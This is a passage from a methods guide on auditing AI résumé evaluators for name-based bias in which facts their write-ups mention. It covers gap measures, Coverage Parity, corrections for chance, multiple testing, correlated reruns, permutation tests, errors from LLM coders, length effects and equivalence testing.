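The coders need a rule for vague mentions, such as whether "career progression" counts as mentioning a promotion. They also need a category for claims that the record doesn't support. For example, Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes justified choosing one of two equally qualified candidates by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. It helps to count these claims separately from omissions, which are a different problem. Cunningham and colleagues did so and found that the differences between political parties came mainly from omission.

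### Adding up the mentions

Suppose every résumé in an audit contains the same ten facts, and the evaluator gives both groups an average score of 7. These invented figures show how often the write-ups mention each fact:

| Fact | Type | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years' experience | Favourable | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Promotion | Favourable | 80% | 68% | +12 |
| Sales award | Favourable | 70% | 61% | +9 |
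| Certificate | Favourable | 45% | 38% | +7 |
| Second language | Favourable | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| Volunteer work | Favourable | 30% | 38% | −8 |
| Employment gap | Unfavourable | 40% | 58% | −18 |
| No degree | Unfavourable | 35% | 43% | −8 |
| Short stay in last job | Unfavourable | 25% | 37% | −12 |
| Missed sales target | Unfavourable | 20% | 22% | −2 |

The last column is the mention-rate gap for each fact. Adding up the percentages shows that group A's write-ups mention an average of 3.6 favourable facts and 1.2 unfavourable ones, while group B's mention 3.3 and 1.6. The *signed gap* combines these figures:

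signed gap = (A's favourable − A's unfavourable) − (B's favourable − B's unfavourable) = (3.6 − 1.2) − (3.3 − 1.6) = 0.7 facts

A positive number means the write-ups favour group A. An auditor who only counted facts would have missed this, because the average write-up mentions 4.8 facts for group A and 4.9 for group B.

The signed gap treats every fact as equally important, so an extra mention of volunteer work offsets an extra mention of an employment gap. An auditor could give some facts more weight, provided someone sets the weights beforehand. The signed gap can also hide differences that cancel out. If an evaluator mentioned leadership more often for men and teamwork more often for women, and the experts had labelled both favourable, the signed gap could be zero.

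The *total absolute gap* avoids this by adding up the sizes of the gaps and ignoring their signs:

total absolute gap = |gap(*f*₁)| + |gap(*f*₂)| + … + |gap(*f*₁₀)| = 0.86 facts

A measure such as total variation distance detects any difference in selection but can't show which group benefits. Mekky and colleagues used total variation distance to compare how often news summaries used gendered words.

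### Coverage Parity

Researchers who study summaries of many documents have a similar problem. A summary of eight product reviews, for example, should represent the positive and negative ones fairly. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits each summary into simple statements and uses a program to estimate how likely each document is to support each statement. A document's *coverage* is its average probability across all the statements in the summary.

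Their measure of a whole system is *Coverage Parity*. For *K* types of document:

Coverage Parity = (|*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + … + |*d*ₖ|) ÷ *K*

Here *d* is the average amount by which documents of one type get more or less coverage than the average document in their set. A value of zero means no type consistently gets more coverage than another. Li and colleagues tested 13 language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and all 13 gave the most extra coverage to negative Amazon reviews.

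Coverage Parity must be adapted before it can compare names. If we use facts instead of documents, group A's write-ups cover 60% of the favourable facts (3.6 of 6), 30% of the unfavourable ones (1.2 of 4) and 48% of all facts. The deviations from the overall share are +0.12 and −0.18, so Coverage Parity is 0.15. For group B, the deviations are +0.06 and −0.09, and Coverage Parity is 0.075. Group B's write-ups look fairer because they cover favourable and unfavourable facts more evenly. But a name-swap audit tests whether the evaluator treats both groups alike, so a mostly positive write-up can be fair if applicants in both groups get one.

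The auditor should keep the signs and compare the groups. Favourable facts get 30 points more coverage than unfavourable ones in group A and 15 points more in group B, so the groups differ by 15 points. Unlike the signed gap, this difference doesn't grow just because a record contains more facts.

Li and colleagues also propose *Equal Coverage*, which averages the size of the imbalance in each summary, regardless of direction. If a system favoured negative reviews in half its summaries and positive reviews in the other half, Coverage Parity would be close to zero and Equal Coverage would be high. An auditor of write-ups can similarly average the gaps across records and then take the absolute value, which detects a consistent preference for one group, or take the absolute value of each record's gap before averaging, which also detects gaps that cancel out across records.

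### Why absolute gaps are never zero

Any measure that ignores signs has a serious drawback, which is that chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose an evaluator ignores names and mentions the promotion in half of all write-ups. With 50 independent write-ups per group, it might mention the promotion 27 times for group A and 22 times for group B. The standard error of the difference is:

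√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.10

Even with no bias, the average absolute difference is 0.10 × √(2 ÷ π), or about 8 percentage points.

In the worked example, with 50 independent write-ups per group, chance alone would produce an average total absolute gap of about 0.71 facts, so the observed 0.86 is weak evidence of bias. The signed gap of 0.7 is better evidence, because chance is equally likely to raise or lower it. If the evaluator chose each fact independently, the signed gap's standard error would be about 0.28, putting the gap about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

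Li and colleagues' results show the same problem. They also scored "summaries" made of randomly chosen sentences, which can't favour any side. On news articles from the political left, centre and right, the random sentences and GPT-3.5 both got an Equal Coverage score of 0.078. The comparison is rough, because a copied sentence covers its source differently from a paraphrase, but a score of 0.078 doesn't have to mean that a model is biased.

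The error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied how differently Republicans and Democrats spoke in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. They defined partisanship as the probability that a listener who hears one phrase, and starts with no idea of the speaker's party, would assign to the correct party. If *r* and *d* are the shares of Republican and Democratic speech that a phrase makes up, the listener's probability that the speaker is a Republican is:

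ρ = *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

Partisanship is the average probability given to the speaker's true party, taken over all phrases and both parties. A value of 0.5 means that the parties speak identically. Estimating partisanship by putting the observed shares into the formula can make rare phrases look perfectly partisan, and many of the 508,352 different phrases in the data were rare. If one Republican used a phrase once and nobody else did, ρ would be 1, the value for a perfectly Republican phrase.

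Gentzkow and colleagues showed how bad this was by assigning parties to speakers at random. This made true partisanship exactly 0.5, but the obvious method still gave estimates far above that. On the real data, the same method gave higher estimates of partisanship for the past than for recent years.

They corrected the problem in two ways. The first was a *leave-out estimator*, which judges each speaker's phrases using only what other speakers said, so a speaker's one-off phrase can't count as evidence of its own partisanship. The second, which they preferred, allowed for differences between speakers, such as their home states, and shrank the estimated party difference for each phrase towards zero unless the data strongly supported it. The corrected estimates were very different from the uncorrected ones. After a one-minute speech, a listener would on average give the speaker's true party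 a probability of 54% in the 1870s, 57% in 1990 and 73% by 2008.

An auditor of write-ups can borrow the leave-out idea if the same types of fact recur across records. The auditor uses half the records to learn the direction of each gap and the other half to measure its size:

corrected gap = sum over facts of (direction in half 1) × (gap in half 2)

The direction is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the difference in one half, and we multiply it by the difference in the other half. If the difference for the employment gap is −18 points in the first half and −10 in the second, that item adds 10 points to the total. If the differences for volunteer work are −8 and +3, it subtracts 3. With no bias, the directions from one half don't predict the differences in the other, so the total averages zero. When there is bias, the method underestimates it somewhat because it will get some directions wrong.

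Comparing many groups makes the original error worse. With eight groups, 50 write-ups each and a true mention rate of 50% in all of them, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 20 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of differences between groups all exaggerate in this way. They recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to chance:

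corrected variance = variance of the groups' rates − average squared standard error

The *bootstrap*, the usual way to get a margin of error, resamples the data at random, which adds further chance variation. In simulations with 100 equally treated groups, Lum and colleagues found that none of the 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance contained the true value. After a second correction for the resampling, 99.7% did. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) points out that small samples can also hide real disparities.

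### Testing ten facts at once

An auditor who tests each of the ten facts at the 5% level will probably expect few false alarms. But if the tests are independent and the evaluator is unbiased, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. With ten facts, each needs a p-value below 0.5%, which can miss real gaps. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, the next with 1.5% and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest of ten p-values were 0.1%, 0.8% and 1.2%, and none of the others passed, Benjamini-Hochberg would accept all three and Bonferroni only the first.

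Choosing one main test in advance is often better. With 50 write-ups per group, none of the ten gaps in the worked example would be individually significant, even before correction. The largest, 18 points for mentions of the employment gap, is 1.8 standard errors from zero. The signed gap is significant because it combines many small differences that mostly favour the same group. An auditor could test the signed gap first, then use the individual gaps to see where it comes from.

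As with the essay feedback, word lists chosen from the data need testing on fresh text, even when the weighted log-odds ratio has discounted rare words. Gentzkow and colleagues divided the speakers into five parts, learned which phrases were partisan from four, and tested those phrases on the fifth. The obvious method seemed far less able to identify a speaker's party when tested on the new speakers.

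When an auditor splits the records this way, all write-ups of a record have to stay in the same half. If three reruns of one essay's feedback went into the first half and two into the second, words specific to that essay would appear in both halves and seem to pass the test.

### Reruns, records and names

The noise calculations above assumed independent write-ups, but reruns of one résumé tend to mention the same facts. If *m* reruns of each record have a correlation of *r*, the number of independent write-ups they are worth is:

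effective number = total write-ups ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

With 200 records, five reruns each and a correlation of 0.5 between reruns of the same record, the 1,000 write-ups provide as much information as about 333 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 3). More reruns would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise this only to 400. Adding another 200 records, with five reruns each, would double it.

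Name-swap pairs reduce the problem. If a résumé has an impressive promotion, the evaluator will tend to mention it under both names, and this shared tendency cancels out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. The relevant correlation is then between the gaps on different reruns, and it should be smaller unless the effect of the name varies a lot from résumé to résumé.

A *paired permutation test* accounts for the correlation without needing a formula for it. The auditor averages the signed gap for each record across all its reruns, then averages these values across records. If names made no difference, swapping the labels A and B on any record would give an equally likely result. The auditor swaps the labels on a random selection of records, recalculates the overall average, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a gap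 at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

All reruns of a record switch labels together, so the test doesn't count them as independent evidence. With five records, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the labels, and the lowest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or about 6%. An audit that small can't reach the 5% level however biased the evaluator is. The same shuffles show how large a total absolute gap would be by chance.

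Nghiem and colleagues applied this kind of test to the lengths of their résumé summaries, shuffling the eight names within each set. The results were statistically significant for all four models, but the largest difference between groups was only 0.71 words or punctuation marks, in summaries that averaged 102.

This test shows that the names matter, but not that the groups do. To test the groups, the auditor should run every record under every name and then shuffle which names belong to which group. This doesn't work with only one name per group. With three names per group, there are 20 possible arrangements and the lowest possible p-value is 10%. With four, there are 70 arrangements and the lowest p-value is about 3%. An audit therefore needs at least four names per group for the shuffle test to give a significant result at the 5% level, however many write-ups it generates.

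A statistical model can also allow for several sources of correlation at once. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 2,976 pairs of scores. Its statistical model let scores vary by résumé, AI system and pair of names, and estimated an advantage of 0.162 points for women (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203). With this model, a few unusual names or résumés would have widened the interval rather than being counted as hundreds of independent results.

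### When the coder makes mistakes

Coding ten facts in 1,000 write-ups takes 10,000 decisions, so many auditors will want a language model to do it. If the coder makes the same mistakes for both groups, the gap shrinks:

observed gap = true gap × (share of real mentions found − share of non-mentions wrongly counted)

A coder that finds 90% of mentions and wrongly counts 5% of non-mentions would shrink a true gap of 15 points to about 13, but it wouldn't create a gap where none exists.

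Coding errors that differ between groups can create a false gap. Suppose half of each group's write-ups mention the promotion, but the coder finds 95% of the mentions for group A and 85% for group B. The observed rates will be 47.5% and 42.5%, a false gap of 5 percentage points. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found such errors in interview coding, where ChatGPT's mistakes varied with whether the person was a refugee and with the gender of their eldest child. Some of the resulting estimates differed greatly from those based on expert coding.

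Hiding the names keeps the coder from reacting to them directly. But if the evaluator describes group B's promotions more vaguely, the coder will still miss more of them, and wording bias will look like a difference in evidence selection.

The auditor can correct for both kinds of error by having people check a random sample:

corrected rate = coder's rate in all write-ups + average of (human code − coder's code) in the checked sample

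Each code is 1 for a mention and 0 for no mention. In the example, the checks should show that the coder's rate is 2.5 points too low for group A and 7.5 points too low for group B. Correcting these errors brings both rates back to 50%. The correction is an estimate, and with 200 checks per group it would add a standard error of about 2 points to the gap.

More elaborate versions include *design-based supervised learning* and *prediction-powered inference*. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that they work because of how people choose the sample to check, so they need no assumptions about the coder's errors. Checking only the write-ups that look doubtful would therefore break the simple formula above. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) says that design-based supervised learning can allow for unequal chances of selection, provided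 every write-up has a nonzero chance that is known to the auditor.

Replacing the coder's answers with human ones where those exist leaves the errors in all the other write-ups. Asking the model to code everything five times won't remove them either, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* cautions that the proper corrections mainly prevent false alarms and don't guarantee that the auditor will detect a real gap. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for these corrections, including an R package called dsl.

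### Longer write-ups mention more facts

If group A's write-ups are longer, they will probably mention more facts of every kind. This affects even the signed gap when a record contains more good facts than bad. If the evaluator wrote 10% more about group A and mentioned every fact 10% more often, the averages of 3.6 and 1.2 would rise to 3.96 and 1.32. The difference would grow by 0.24 facts, although the mix hadn't changed.

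The share of mentioned facts that are favourable doesn't depend on length in this way. In the worked example, it is 75% for group A (3.6 of 4.8) and 67% for group B (3.3 of 4.9), so length can't explain that difference.

Many researchers instead adjust for length, for example by dividing word counts by the total number of words, as Subbiah and colleagues do. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, were concerned that a long summary can dilute its errors. They scored medical summaries by GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen2.5 14B and Longformer on which age-related details they kept or invented, and added a penalty for text over a set limit:

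penalty = (length − limit) ÷ limit

But the name can change the length of the write-up. If an evaluator writes 60 words about Washington and 100 about Walsh, and leaves out Washington's promotion for lack of space, the name led to the omission by shortening the write-up. Adjusting for length would remove that part of the effect, a mistake that *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls over-control bias. The auditor should report the unadjusted gap as the main result, and can use the adjusted gap to learn how much of it length accounts for.

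### Keeping only pairs with equal scores

Analysing only the pairs in which both copies got the same score can produce badly wrong results, because the name may affect the score too. An auditor might reasonably consider this approach because biased emphasis is hardest to notice when the scores are equal.

Suppose an evaluator mentions the promotion in half its write-ups under either name, so the true mention-rate gap is zero. It gives 7 points if it mentions the promotion and 6 if it doesn't, then takes a point off everyone in group B. A pair can turn out in four equally likely ways:

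| Mentions A's promotion | Mentions B's promotion | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7 | 6 |
| Yes | No | 7 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| No | No | 6 | 5 |

The scores match only when the evaluator mentions B's promotion and not A's, so the gap among pairs with equal scores is −100 points. The auditor would conclude that the evaluator strongly favours group B, even though it penalises everyone in that group.

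The same selection can hide a real gap. Suppose the evaluator takes no points off but mentions the promotion for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The scores then match only if the evaluator mentions both promotions or neither, so the gap among those pairs is zero even though the true gap is 20 percentage points. Real scores depend on many facts, so the distortion would usually be milder than in these examples.

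Researchers in medicine and discrimination have the same problem. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* discusses a trial in which aggressive treatment prevents some cases of kidney failure. Comparing heart attacks only among patients whose kidneys failed would be misleading, because those whose kidneys failed despite aggressive treatment may have been sicker to begin with. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) discusses studies of people who have been arrested, when the arrests themselves may result from discrimination.

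However, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that comparing cases with equal values of an intermediate outcome is valid if the treatment doesn't affect that outcome. If a résumé would get a 7 under both names on every run, the auditor can safely compare its write-ups, although the result won't apply to résumés whose scores change. But one matching pair of scores may be luck. This is a problem for anyone who reuses Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applications with matching decisions, because each version got only one response.

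The safest approach is to keep every pair and report the gap in scores next to the gap in mentions, as in the worked example. An auditor who wants to study equal scores could use one set of reruns to find résumés with the same average score under both names, then count mentions in a fresh set of reruns, without dropping any.

Some employers' systems produce the score first and request the write-up separately. For these, the auditor can put the same score of 7 into both write-up requests and change only the name, so the score is part of the record and the name can't affect it. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* makes a related argument about discrimination by a later decision-maker, such as a prosecutor who first learns of a person's race after the arrest. This test would cover only bias that enters during the write-up, not bias in the original score.

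### Showing that a gap is small

An audit that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. To claim that an evaluator treats both groups alike, the auditor needs an equivalence test like the ones Vohra and Ravikiran used on AI scores. At the 5% level, this test checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the chosen limit on both sides of zero.

Suppose the limit is 0.2 facts and the observed signed gap is 0.05. With 50 independent write-ups per group and mention rates like those in the worked example, the 90% interval would run from about −0.42 to 0.52. The gap isn't statistically significant, but the auditor can't rule out a bias more than twice the limit. With about 1,130 write-ups per group, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.15, and the auditor could claim the signed gap is within the limit. The claim would cover only the signed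 gap, which can be small when large gaps in the mention rates of individual facts cancel out.

A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. The length differences that Nghiem and colleagues found are probably an example, since few readers would notice that a summary was less than one word longer.

Choosing the limit is the hard part. Ideally, it would come from an experiment showing how many extra facts it takes to change whom managers interview. Without one, the limit is a matter of judgement, and an employer who wants the audit to find no bias has a reason to set it high. The auditor should therefore publish the limit before generating any write-ups.
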